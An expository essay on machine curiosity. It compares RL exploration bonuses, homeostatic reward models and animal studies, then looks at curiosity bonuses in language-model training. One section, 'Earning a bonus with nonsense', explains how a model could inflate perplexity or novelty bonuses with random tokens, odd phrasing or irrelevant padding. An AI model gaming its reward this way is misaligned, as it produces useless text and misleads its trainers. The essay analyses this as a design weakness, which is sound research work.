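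An agent with a prediction-error bonus has a forward model that predicts what the agent will see in the box. If the model gives each object a probability, it represents both answers. But a model trained to minimise squared error tends to predict the average of the two pictures, which matches neither. In the usual designs, the policy doesn't receive the prediction. The bonus arrives only after the agent has opened the box, a limitation that Ady and colleagues call reactivity. The agent will therefore go to a new box only if earlier experience with similar things has made that action valuable.

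Nor does the agent stop after one look. Neural networks learn in small steps, so the model will still be partly wrong next time, and the agent will get a smaller bonus for looking again. (Staying at a noisy television is weaker evidence that the agent isn't curious about a question, since each picture might settle one question and raise another.)

A bonus for learning progress doesn't require a set of answers either, because it compares prediction errors from two different times. Oudeyer and Kaplan's robot chose among regions of its experience, and a region is more like a topic than a question. An agent of this kind loses interest when it stops improving, whether it has found the answer or is stuck. The reward also comes late. On the first visit there is no earlier error to compare with, so the agent is rewarded for learning what is in the box only when it opens the box again. A reader with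 this motive would get no reward for discovering the murderer until they reread the page.

The program that Nagel mentions is by Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*. It controls a sphere with a camera in a simulated room ten metres square, and can push and turn objects that are in view and within two metres. In the version that played most with objects, the *world-model* looks at images from before and after an action and infers what the action was. A second network, the *self-model*, takes the last two images and a proposed action. It then predicts how large the world-model's error will be at each of the next few steps, giving a probability for each size of error. The program adds up the expected errors and favours actions with a higher total:

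probability of an action ∝ exp(*k* × total expected error)

The fixed number *k* determines how strong the preference is. Suppose *k* = 5, the self-model looks one step ahead, and the error can only be 0 or 1. If the self-model assigns a probability of 0.1 to an error of 1 after turning to the wall and 0.7 after pushing a ball, the agent is e³, or about 20, times as likely to push the ball as to turn to the wall.

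At first the agent mostly moved itself around. The world-model's error fell as it learned about these movements, then rose again when the agent turned to objects. Eventually the agent had an object in view and within reach in about 60 percent of frames, compared with 0.4 percent for an agent that trained the same world-model but acted at random. On a separate set of interactions with objects, its world-model identified the force correctly 51 percent of the time, against 42 percent for the random agent. With two objects in the room and a self-model that predicted forty steps ahead, the agent also gathered both objects and played with them together. It didn't do this when the self-model predicted only five steps ahead.

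The self-model can predict error before the agent acts. When no object was in view, for instance, it predicted more error if the agent turned round to look for one. But it distinguishes only between sizes of error, not between possible answers to a question. Similarly, a student may expect to do badly in a geography test without having any geography question in mind. The world-model does represent alternatives, since it assigns probabilities to the actions the agent might have taken, but the policy uses only the expected error.

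The self-model also doesn't distinguish what the world-model hasn't learned yet from what it can never learn. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still no matter how hard it pushes, so the images don't show how strong the force was. If the self-model correctly predicts a large error here, the agent has a reason to keep pressing. Haber and colleagues tried another version that predicts features of the next image, but it was unclear whether this fully solved the problem. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) still uses a predictive world model to generate the intrinsic reward.

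| Agent's motive | Represents possible answers | Acts to settle which is right | Stops when it is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Only if its model gives probabilities | Only through values learned from similar cases | No, but the bonus fades with repeated looks |
| Learning progress | Only if its model gives probabilities | Chooses topics where it is improving | Roughly, but also stops when it is stuck |
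| Expected error (Haber and colleagues) | In the world-model, but the policy doesn't use them | Chooses actions where it expects to be wrong | Moves on from what it has learned, but not from noise |

None of these agents has a concept of knowledge, so none is curious on the metacognitive account as Carruthers understands it. The questioning account probably excludes them too, because the part of each agent that represents the alternatives, if it has one, doesn't direct its actions.

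The agents come closer to being curious on Carruthers's later view, but each has only some of the signals he describes. Haber and colleagues' self-model gives something like a signal of ignorance, and a learning-progress bonus gives something like a signal that learning is happening. A plain prediction-error bonus gives neither, since it arrives after the action and rewards the agent for being wrong. An agent that looked where it expected to be ignorant, and was rewarded for learning progress, would have most of what the motoric theory requires, provided that a number in a program can play the role of attraction. Haber and colleagues suggest adding learning progress to their own agent. So if the motoric theory is right, a fairly simple program could be curious.

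### An agent that goes to find out

*Specific Machine Curiosity* (Ady, 2023) compares existing curiosity methods on simple test problems. It draws on these comparisons and on research on people and animals to list five properties that most curious machines lack. The first is directedness: a curious learner acts to find the particular thing it doesn't know. In one study that Ady and colleagues cite, more people took the stairs when researchers put a trivia question beside a lift, with a notice that the answer was in the stairwell. Another is that curiosity ceases when satisfied. People who had seen only a blurred picture reported more curiosity than people who had also seen the clear version.

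Learners also voluntarily expose themselves to curiosity, for example by buying detective novels, even though not knowing can be unpleasant. The remaining properties are transience, meaning that curiosity tends to end when the learner is distracted, and coherent long-term learning, in which new curiosity builds on what the learner already knows.

Voluntary exposure depends on distinguishing the place where a question arises from the place where its answer is, which bonuses tend to blur. Someone who has finished a good mystery goes back to the bookshop for another rather than rereading the last page. Ady and colleagues built a small agent that behaves this way. It moves around an 11-by-11 grid whose central square stands for the bookshop, and it receives no reward from the environment. Whenever it enters the bookshop, the program picks one of nine squares near the top as a target and computes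 temporary values that rise towards it. The agent follows these values straight to the target. When it arrives, the program removes the target and resets the values to zero.

A change to the usual learning rule makes the agent come back to the bookshop:

change in V(x) = α × [R + γV(x′) − V(x) − C(x)]

V(x) is the lasting value of the agent's current square, x′ is the next square, R is the reward (always zero here), and α sets the size of the learning step. C(x) is the temporary value, which is negative while the agent is on its way to a target, so subtracting it raises V(x). If C(x) is −3, α is 0.01 and the other terms are zero, V(x) rises by 0.03. Squares further from the target have more negative temporary values, so the bookshop gains more than squares near the target. In Ady and colleagues' 30 trials of 5,000 steps, the bookshop ended, on average, with the highest lasting value on the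 grid, and the agent's visits were concentrated there and on the way to it.

This agent goes directly to its target, stops pursuing it after one visit and returns to the place where new searches start. But Ady and colleagues specified by hand when it becomes curious and where the answer is, and they gave it a perfect model of the grid. They did this to study the other properties without solving these problems first. As a result, the target is only a location. The agent doesn't represent different things that it might find there, and it doesn't learn any fact when it arrives. Without the bookshop story, it would be just as natural to describe the agent as running errands as to call it curious.

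Reinforcement learning can supply the missing set of answers. An agent that seeks expected information gain may not yet know whether a lever rings a bell. It represents both possibilities and values pulling the lever because that would show which is true. Once it knows, it has no further reason to pull the lever. On the questioning account, this agent is a good candidate for being curious about whether the lever rings the bell. But its designer had to provide the two possibilities, whereas the reader who notices a dark splash on a wall comes up with the question unaided.

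## Satiation, habituation and boredom

An agent that has learned whether a lever rings a bell can stop investigating permanently, whereas an animal that has eaten stops looking for food only until it is hungry again. Bonuses for surprise and novelty also fade, though not always for the same reason as hunger, and whether they return depends on the formula the designer uses to calculate them.

### A reward modelled on hunger

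Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine Hull's theory of drives with reinforcement learning. In their model, the body has a set point for each quantity it regulates, such as glucose or temperature. The drive measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

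reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the body regulates only its food level, the set point is 10, and the drive is the squared distance from it. Two units of food then bring these rewards:

| Level before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same food is five times as rewarding when the animal's energy level is 4 as when it is 8, and at level 10 eating it is a punishment. As the animal uses up energy, its level falls and the food becomes rewarding again.

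An agent with this reward gains nothing by starving itself so that it can eat a bigger meal. Eating its way from level 4 to level 10 earns a total of 36. Going down to 0 first earns −64, and the climb to 10 then earns 100, for the same total of 36. If the climb comes one step later and the discount factor is 0.9, the detour earns only −64 + 90 = 26. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, as long as later rewards count for less, the policy that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points, with later deviations discounted in the same way.

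Hull's theory had trouble explaining why food delivered straight into a vein isn't rewarding, even though it reduces the need for food. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a food will reduce that need, and computes the reward from this estimate. They apply the idea to an older experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to press a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for some animals and directly to the stomach for others. Animals that received the water by mouth pressed the yellow key more and more, then gradually stopped, while those that received it in the stomach never began pressing it regularly.

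The animals stopped pressing the green key because it no longer brought water, and the yellow key because they were no longer thirsty. The falling rate of pressing alone would not have been enough to tell unlearning from satiation. In further tests, the animals stopped after the same amount of water whether or not it came by mouth, so the taste of the water rewarded them but the water itself satisfied them.

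A drive-reduction reward can be distorted and still have a limit. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed amount to the reward for very tasty food. If this amount is 5, eating two units at level 10 gives a reward of −4 + 5 = 1, so the agent keeps eating. At level 12, the reward would be −12 + 5 = −7, so it stops. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to the appetite for salt.

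### Why a count bonus resembles habituation

A count bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, also falls, from 1 on the first visit to 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. But it never turns negative, so frequent visits alone never give the agent a reason to avoid a room. The bonus also never recovers, however long the agent stays away, because N can't go down.

Visits to one room also leave the bonus for every other room unchanged. An animal that has filled up on bread has less appetite for rice. An agent that has visited one room a hundred times still gets 1 for entering another, and after a thousand new rooms it gets 1 for the next. Nothing in the agent fills up. This is what we would expect of habituation, in which a response weakens because the same stimulus keeps recurring, while a different stimulus can still produce a full response. The drive-reduction reward, by contrast,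 resembles satiation. (The match with habituation isn't perfect either, since an animal's habituated response usually recovers after a rest.)

The total rewards also differ. Without discounting, an agent at level 4 can collect at most 36 from food before its level falls again. Visiting a single room yields a total of about 18.6 after a hundred visits and about 199 after ten thousand, and the total grows without limit even though each visit adds less than the one before.

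The bonus determines which stimuli count as the same, so an agent can habituate too broadly. In *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions*, Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues describe a corridor of tiles that alternate between blue and white until the last few, which are all blue. The agent sees only the tile it is standing on. With random network distillation, its bonus vanishes long before the end and doesn't return when the pattern breaks, because a blue tile is familiar even in an unexpected place.

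Ramesh and colleagues instead ask several networks to predict a discounted total of features the agent has yet to observe. The bonus is the networks' error multiplied by their disagreement, and it rises again at the odd tiles. They also tested the agents on a chain of 100 stages, where only one of the ten possible actions at each stage kept the agent on the right path. After 20 million frames, agents with the new bonus had reached the end in all ten runs, while agents with the distillation bonus had reached stage 46 on average.

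### Making the bonus return

Designers often want a bonus to fade so that the task's own reward can take over, but the fading can also keep an agent from returning to a place it has only partly explored. Suppose an agent starts between two long corridors, explores the near half of the left one, and then happens to turn right. When it finishes the right corridor, it has little reason to go back to the left one, because it has already used up most of the bonus in the near half, even though the far half still offers the full bonus. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, call this *detachment*, because the algorithm has lost track of a promising place to explore from. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) attributes it to a combination of distance and forgetting, since a neural network has difficulty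 keeping an accurate value for a distant place that the agent no longer visits.

*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent whose novelty bonus returns in each new episode, such as a new play of a game. The agent has a memory of what it has encountered in the current episode, and the program empties this memory when the next one begins. The bonus is roughly 1/√n, where n measures how many similar situations are in the memory. It falls as the agent keeps returning to a room, but in the next episode the room brings a full bonus again, even if the agent has visited it thousands of times before. The program also multiplies the bonus by a factor of between 1 and 5, computed by random network distillation. This factor is higher for situations that are new over the agent's whole life, and falls to 1 as they become familiar. The agent averaged 8,400 points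 on *Pitfall!*, where an agent with only the distillation bonus had found nothing. Agent57, its successor, also uses a memory that resets.

The bonus comes back in full when an episode ends, however long the agent has been away from the room, so its recovery has little to do with lack. It is as if an animal became hungry at midnight regardless of when it last ate. Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+ agent of 1990, which Ady and colleagues describe, comes closer to hunger. Its bonus for a state grows with the time since its last visit, which gives the agent a reason to go back and check whether anything has changed. But the time is counted separately for each state, so visiting one room doesn't reduce the bonus for visiting another.

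| Reward | What makes it fall | Can it turn negative? | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive reduction | Getting closer to the set point | Yes, past the set point | Using up what the body has stored |
| Count bonus | Repeated visits | No | Nothing |
| *Never Give Up* bonus | Repeated visits within an episode | No | A new episode |
| Dyna-Q+ bonus | A visit | No | Time away from the state |

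Restoring the bonus doesn't by itself cure detachment, because the agent could collect the restored bonus in the near half of the left corridor and then turn away again. Ecoffet and colleagues' method, Go-Explore, uses an archive instead of a bonus. The program shrinks each screen and groups those that then look alike. For each group, it stores a situation and the best route to it found so far. It then repeatedly picks a stored situation, returns to it, explores from there with random actions and adds any new groups to the archive.

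Returning before exploring addresses another problem, which Ecoffet and colleagues call *derailment*. An agent that acts randomly one time in twenty has only a 0.6 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a random action. The main version of Go-Explore avoids this by restoring a saved simulator state. It later uses the best routes as demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with some randomness.

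These policies averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, against 11,618 for the best earlier method that Ecoffet and colleagues cite. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put an object on one of four shelves. An agent with a count bonus earned no reward in a billion frames, although it grouped situations in the same way as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found ways to put the object on every shelf in a fiftieth as many frames.

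It would still be odd to credit Go-Explore's trained policy with a desire to explore. The archive comes closer than a visit count to representing what remains to be explored, but in the main version it is part of the search program. The policy learns how to score points from the routes that the search found.

### Boredom

In Schmidhuber's simplest design, the controller is rewarded for the world model's error. "Boredom" there is just a name for the controller moving elsewhere once the model predicts a place well, and it needs no separate signal. He later treated boredom as a lack of learning progress, so he counts both white noise and a permanently dark room as boring.

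A designer can instead give boredom a separate signal. Suppose a number *b* rises by 0.1 at each step on which the agent learns nothing and drops to 0 as soon as it learns something, and the program subtracts *b* from the reward. Suppose also that the agent can earn 0.5 points per step by repeating a familiar action. If its bonus for the action has merely faded, it still earns those points and may continue forever. With the boredom signal, the penalty exceeds the points from the sixth step onwards, so the agent has a reason to interrupt its work and learn something, which can be almost anything learnable. This signal is more like an appetite than a count bonus is, because it grows while the agent goes without learning, subsides when the agent learns, and then returns.

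According to Ady and colleagues, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne doubted that curiosity motivates exploration meant only to relieve boredom or increase stimulation.

Psychologists disagree about what boredom is for. Some think it signals that a person's attention could be put to better use. If so, a dull lecture should be more boring when there is a phone within reach. An agent that always compares the values of its options would not need this signal. If staying is worth 3 and leaving is worth 5, it leaves anyway. But the signal could still be useful to a creature for which comparing options takes effort, because it would indicate when the comparison is worth making.

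Others connect boredom with a loss of meaning. On their account, people become bored when what they are doing serves nothing they care about. Someone memorising a telephone directory can make steady progress and be bored throughout, although a bonus for learning progress would keep rewarding the work. The opportunity-cost account can explain this too, since there is nearly always something better to do. But if the only alternative were staring at a wall, it would predict little boredom with the directory, while the loss-of-meaning account would predict a lot. None of the machine bonuses has a counterpart to meaning in this sense, because none depends on whether the learning serves a further purpose.

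### Exploration in hungry and well-fed animals

If curiosity were one drive among others, hunger should interfere with it. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, being short of one thing can make it less rewarding to obtain another. They don't include a need for novelty, but we can see what would follow if there were one. One version of their formula that fits the squared distances above is:

drive = √(a⁴ + b⁴)

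Here *a* is the shortage of novelty and *b* is the shortage of food. Suppose exploring reduces *a* from 6 to 4. If the animal isn't hungry, the reward is 36 − 16 = 20. If the animal is also 6 units short of food, the reward is only about 11.5.

In John Dashiell's experiment, hungry rats explored their fresh bedding before eating. This doesn't refute such a model, because a large enough shortage of novelty could outweigh hunger, and the rats put off eating only for a while. But Nagel reports that rats also actively explore mazes when they have just been fed, so immediate hunger can't be what makes them explore.

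The octopus evidence is more of a problem for the model. In *Exploration and Habituation in Intact Free Moving Octopus vulgaris* (2006), Kuba, Byrne and colleagues gave fourteen octopuses two Lego blocks, along with clams and mussels, either 2 or 24 hours after feeding them. Nagel reports that hunger made them touch the food more but not the toys. Hunger should have made them touch the toys more if they had mistaken the toys for food, and less if novelty were a drive that competed with hunger. The two effects could have cancelled out, and a study of fourteen animals may miss a small difference. Kuba and colleagues describe hunger as a motive for exploration, which is why they varied it. Still, hunger clearly didn't affect how the octopuses handled the toys in the way it affected how they handled the food.

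The octopuses habituated within a session, but only five of the fourteen showed a significant decline in responses from one session to the next. Many of them may therefore have regained interest between sessions, which a plain count bonus would not produce.

Rats also seem sensitive to how recently they have been somewhere. When experimenters put them back at a fork in a maze, they tend to take the branch they didn't take last time. This preference largely disappears when both branches soon lead to the same place, so the rats seem to be choosing a less recently visited place and not just a different turn. Nagel points out that this suits a forager, because the longer it has been away from a place, the more likely food is to have appeared there. After a hundred visits to each branch, a count bonus would barely distinguish them, whereas a bonus that grows with absence would still favor the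 one visited less recently.

### Is curiosity an appetite?

Nagel describes curiosity as an appetite for surprise and, in *Knowledge and surprise* (2023), as a thirst for knowledge gain. Some evidence suggests that unsatisfied curiosity resembles an unmet need. Ady and colleagues cite research by Wiggin and colleagues in which people whose curiosity was left unsatisfied were more likely to make indulgent choices, such as buying luxuries.

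But an answer to one question doesn't seem to reduce curiosity about the next the way a first course usually reduces the appetite for a second. In an experiment by Fastrich and Murayama, also cited by Ady and colleagues, people answered a series of trivia questions. When they were curious about one answer, they were more likely to be curious about the next, whether or not they had been told the first. Hunger also brings an animal back to the same food, whereas specific curiosity ends once the question is answered. Curiosity about a question is therefore probably not an appetite even in people, though boredom may be one.

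Checking whether an agent stops pursuing something once it gets it tells us only a limited amount about desire. A stamp collector who finds a rare stamp may want the next one just as much, and we don't conclude that he never wanted the first. Similarly, if an agent never tires of earning a novelty bonus, that is evidence against an appetite, but not against a desire. If an agent trained on a count bonus wants to see a particular room, seeing it satisfies the desire, but if it wants to see new rooms, each success removes one target and leaves the desire as strong as before.

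Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues note that, because their bonus never vanishes, the exploration it produces can't easily be turned off. Their agent receives its latest bonus as an input, which gives it some information about how new its surroundings are, but no amount of novelty will make it stop looking for more. To be able to turn exploration off, they train one network to follow a family of policies, each with its own weight β on the bonus, and tell the network which β to use. When they set β to 0, it plays only for points, however much of the game it has left unexplored.

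## Curiosity bonuses in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers treat this as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the language model is the policy. Adding the new token to the end of the text gives the next state. The model usually gets a single reward when the response is finished, such as 1 if a program finds that the answer to a maths problem is correct.

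The bonuses designed for games don't carry over easily to language models. A forward model would have nothing to learn, because the text so far and the next token completely determine the next state. Visit counts also work poorly, because nearly every long text is new. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possibilities for the next two tokens alone. And since the model has already trained on so much text, a new sentence may express something it had already learned. The designer therefore has to choose whether to reward new tokens, new answers or new meanings.

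Designers want a bonus because training on correct answers alone tends to narrow what the model writes. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one response in four is correct, it has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong response has an advantage of about −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

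### Perplexity and disagreement

In *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried turning each response into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and counting how many fell into each of a set of cells. Most responses landed in the same cell or in neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

They then used the model's own probabilities:

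bonus = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the response, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it chose. The bonus is the logarithm of a standard measure called perplexity. A three-token response with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 has a bonus of 0.92, while one with a probability of 0.9 for every token has a bonus of 0.11.

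Dai and colleagues cap the bonus relative to the ordinary reward *r*:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × bonus)

The designer sets ω, κ and α. Suppose ω and α are 1, κ is 2, and *r* is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The cap is then 0.5. The response with the less likely tokens gets 1.5 if it is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong, and the other gets 1.11 if it is correct and −0.89 if it is wrong. Training therefore most strongly favours unusual correct answers and discourages confident mistakes. A bonus for the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities couldn't single out a confident mistake, because that entropy is the same whichever token the model chooses.

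For training methods that also learn values, Dai and colleagues use a different bonus, the standard deviation of the estimates from several value estimators. The estimators share one network, and each learns from a random part of the responses. If three estimators put the value of a half-finished solution at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the bonus is about 0.24. If their estimates later move closer together, to 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, it falls to about 0.04. During training the average disagreement fell steadily, and the estimators disagreed less about the training questions than about questions from two other sets, much as one would expect of a count bonus.

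Both bonuses brought modest gains. On four mathematics benchmarks, a model with four billion parameters averaged 9.2 percent before reinforcement learning, 48.2 percent after ordinary GRPO and 50.6 percent after GRPO with the perplexity bonus. The 50.6 percent came from the best of four schedules, which kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly. When the bonus's weight stayed constant, the average was 48.2 percent, the same as without it.

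### Distance in meaning and random networks

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, define novelty by meaning. For each question, their program stores the embeddings of earlier responses and compares a new response with the most similar one:

bonus = 1 − highest similarity to another response to the same question

Only correct responses receive the bonus. If the closest other response has a similarity of 0.95, the bonus is 0.05, and at 0.6 it is 0.4. The program adds the bonus after computing the GRPO advantage, so a group of four correct answers still trains the model to prefer the unusual ones. Dai and colleagues' failure with embeddings does not necessarily count against this method, which uses small differences between answers to the same question that a coarse grid of cells would discard.

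Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, adapt random network distillation, in which a predictor learns to match a fixed random network and the predictor's error serves as the bonus. At first they applied it after every token, so five responses to one question, between 253 and 701 tokens long, produced 2,434 partial texts for the predictor to learn from. Long partial texts were rarer because only long responses contain them, so they stayed unfamiliar to the predictor and the bonus could favour length. The researchers now give the predictor each finished response once. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they give the bonus only for *wrong* answers, because they think this is where the model still needs to explore.

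| Bonus | Model and test | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (Dai and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B, four maths benchmarks | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| Disagreement of 16 value estimators (Dai and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B, four maths benchmarks | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| Semantic distance (Hu and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B, six maths benchmarks | 47.1% | 51.1% |
| Random network (Gao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B, number puzzles | 67.1% | 71.3% |

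The rows come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Hu and colleagues' full system reached 52.0 percent, but it also restarts hard problems from promising partial solutions. With sixteen attempts per problem, the semantic bonus alone raised the share of problems the model solved at least once from 66.4 to 70.6 percent, which suggests that the model found a wider range of solutions. On school maths problems, Gao and colleagues' bonus raised accuracy only from 80.8 to 82.5 percent, a gain not much larger than the variation they report between runs.

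### Earning a bonus with nonsense

A model can raise its perplexity bonus by choosing words to which it assigns low probability, whether or not they make sense. For responses of a fixed length, the policy with the highest expected bonus would choose every token uniformly at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each would contribute log 50,000, or about 10.8. Unlike an agent in a maze, which has to find a television to watch static, a language model can generate random output itself.

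Dai and colleagues cap how much a model can gain this way, but a correct answer still earns more if the model pads it with odd phrasing, up to the cap. Hu and colleagues restrict their bonus to correct answers, but if the checking program looks only at the final answer, an irrelevant paragraph before it could still make the response look new. Gao and colleagues' bonus could even make a strange wrong answer more likely, since a bonus of 1 would raise the answer's advantage from −0.58 to 0.42.

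Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to filter out such noise in *Count Counts*. They train a second network to estimate how often the model has produced similar text. They keep the bonus only for the highest-scoring tokens in a response, and only where several occur in a row. In maths tasks where the model can't run code, they also ignore any code it writes. The bonus is the square root of the summed uncertainty, so a hundred tokens, each with an uncertainty of 1, earn a total of 10 instead of 100. This reduces the advantage of long responses. Someone still has to decide which kinds of unusual text are irrelevant.

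### Sampling and investigating

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents "explore stochastically" and not curiously. Once training is over, a language model is a fixed function from a text to the probabilities of the next token. Engineers can make its choices more random, draw many samples, search through alternatives or add retrieved documents to the prompt. These methods change what the function receives or how the program samples from it, but the function stays the same. In their view a curious agent instead does the following:

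1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context, the limited amount of text that the model can use at once.
5. In open-ended settings, it also chooses what to try to predict.

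An agent that does the first four in a domain chosen by people counts as curious, and one that does all five counts as an open-ended curious agent. Suppose two agents are studying a new material. One generates many hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its context, which is not investigating in this sense. The other is investigating, because it works out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, runs the experiment that would best distinguish the hypotheses, and carries the result forward.

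Amayuelas and colleagues argue that CDE fails at the first step because perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about its own output, not about what the environment will do. They are right about perplexity, but they don't discuss the disagreement bonus, which is a harder case. The value estimators predict whether a checking program will accept the answer, and the program's result comes from outside the model. The bonus also draws the model towards responses on which the estimators disagree. But this version doesn't learn *during* the task, since the estimators and the model change only between rounds of training.

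In response to possible objections, Amayuelas and colleagues argue that the weight changes made by reinforcement learning come too late to guide the next action in the same task. They also argue that an agent with tools can interact with the world, running commands and reading the results, without improving any prediction. Agents that store notes on past failures or a library of skills retain information, but they don't choose actions to improve their predictions.

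Some of these requirements fit a useful investigator better than they fit curiosity itself. A person with severe amnesia may badly want to know what is in a box, even though they will forget it within minutes. An agent that lost what it had learned when its context filled up would be a poor scientist, but the forgetting alone would not show that it had never wanted to find anything out.

### Can learning within the context support curiosity?

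In-context learning is the most serious alternative that Amayuelas and colleagues consider. A language model's predictions often improve as its context fills with observations, even though its weights stay fixed. The researchers accept that this could meet the first two requirements, but object that it doesn't make the model choose actions for what it would learn from them, and that the improvement disappears once the context is gone.

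In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) train a sequence model to predict observations in many environments and then freeze it. A separate policy learns to choose actions whose resulting observations improve the frozen model's later predictions. The program scores each observation by comparing how well the model predicts everything that follows when that observation is in its context and when it is hidden.

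Suppose a lever either always rings a bell or never does, with equal odds. After one pull, the model predicts the second result with certainty. If the program hides the first result, the model gives the second a probability of 0.5. The first pull therefore earns 1 bit, which equals its information gain. Hiding the first result makes no difference to predictions from the third pull onwards, because the second result already shows which kind of lever it is. Repeated tosses of a fair coin earn nothing, because one toss doesn't help to predict the next.

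The score can still be wrong when an action has a lasting effect. If an agent rolls a die and leaves it on the table, seeing a four lets it predict that the next look will also show a four. The agent earns about 2.6 bits for the roll, though it has learned nothing about how dice behave, and it can roll again to earn more. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward computed from finitely many of the model's predictions equals the expected information gain in every environment of this kind. If an action's result doesn't depend on the current state, as in many experiments, their score approaches the true information gain over long runs. They confirmed this in controlled continuous and symbolic environments, where the trained policies explored well.

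Amayuelas and colleagues read this as showing that the approach works only when actions don't change the environment, but the proof rules out only an exact measure of information gain. A biased measure might still guide an agent well enough, as curiosity does in people even though it sometimes draws them to slot machines. The policy here can choose actions in order to learn, but the model's weights never change. The experiments don't address whether anything lasts beyond the context.

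### Learning without a reward

Another way to look for curiosity is to test whether a model learns without reward. In 1929, Hugh Blodgett reported that rats that had wandered through a maze without food improved abruptly once food appeared. The psychologist Edward Tolman later called this latent learning. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect in language models. The models first answered questions without any program checking their answers. Training treated every answer as equally good by setting its advantage to 1, and limited how far the model could change. Ordinary rewarded training followed.

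Across six models, the unrewarded phase raised average accuracy on maths benchmarks by between 2.4 and 12.9 points. The models that then received rewards finished 0.4 to 3.1 points ahead of models rewarded throughout. The largest Llama model went from 9.4 to 22.3 percent without rewards and then to 41.3 percent with them, compared with 40.6 percent for rewarded training alone. Because these are the best average scores reached, they overstate any trained model's improvement over its untrained starting point. Some of the early gain may also come from models settling on a consistent answer format.

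The comparison with rats is also loose. A rat in a maze encounters walls and turnings it has never seen before, whereas a model practising maths receives only the text it has just written. Xiong and colleagues' proof that the unrewarded phase helps assumes that the model's sampling already leans towards better tokens, so training can strengthen that tendency. The perplexity bonus does nearly the opposite, favouring text the model was unlikely to write. Both procedures raised scores, so a higher score after "exploration" is weak evidence that the model was seeking anything new.

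### Choosing what to learn

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what models seek. It compared 175 people with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments. Each model played an alchemy game 50 times. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions, guessed its recipe and learned whether the guess was right. Each recipe was an ordered sequence of two or four ingredients, and some recipes shared hidden parts. Players then took a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones. The people received no extra pay or credit for learning recipes, so much of their effort to learn was presumably intrinsically motivated.

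People brewed the potion they had chosen on 40 percent of turns and got 64 percent right on the six familiar potions in the test. They varied widely, but tended to work out one recipe after another and then practise them in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people during the game but did much worse in the test, because they had kept brewing potions they already knew how to make. Claude and Centaur did poorly during the game. Gemini scored almost perfectly on the familiar potions and repeated its last choice about as often as people did, but its runs differed less from one another than people's did. Asking GPT-5 and Qwen3 to reason step by step narrowed the gap between their game and test results but did not make their choices of potion much more like people's.

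GPT-5 passed up chances to learn when all it stood to lose was an easy success, which is some evidence against curiosity in that setting. But it ran with minimal reasoning and may have treated success on each turn as the goal. Gemini did learn the recipes, so behaving differently from people doesn't by itself show a lack of curiosity. The experiment shows how some widely used models from 2025 or earlier behave when left to choose, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on a curiosity bonus.

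### Uncertainty about words

A perplexity bonus measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, which may not reflect ignorance of the world. Asked for another word for "big", a model might give "large" a probability of 0.5 because "huge" would do as well. If it writes "large" as a single token, the bonus is 0.69, though there is nothing to find out. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.99. The bonus is then 0.01, although the answer is wrong. When CDE penalises such a confident mistake, it relies on the checking program to identify the answer as wrong.

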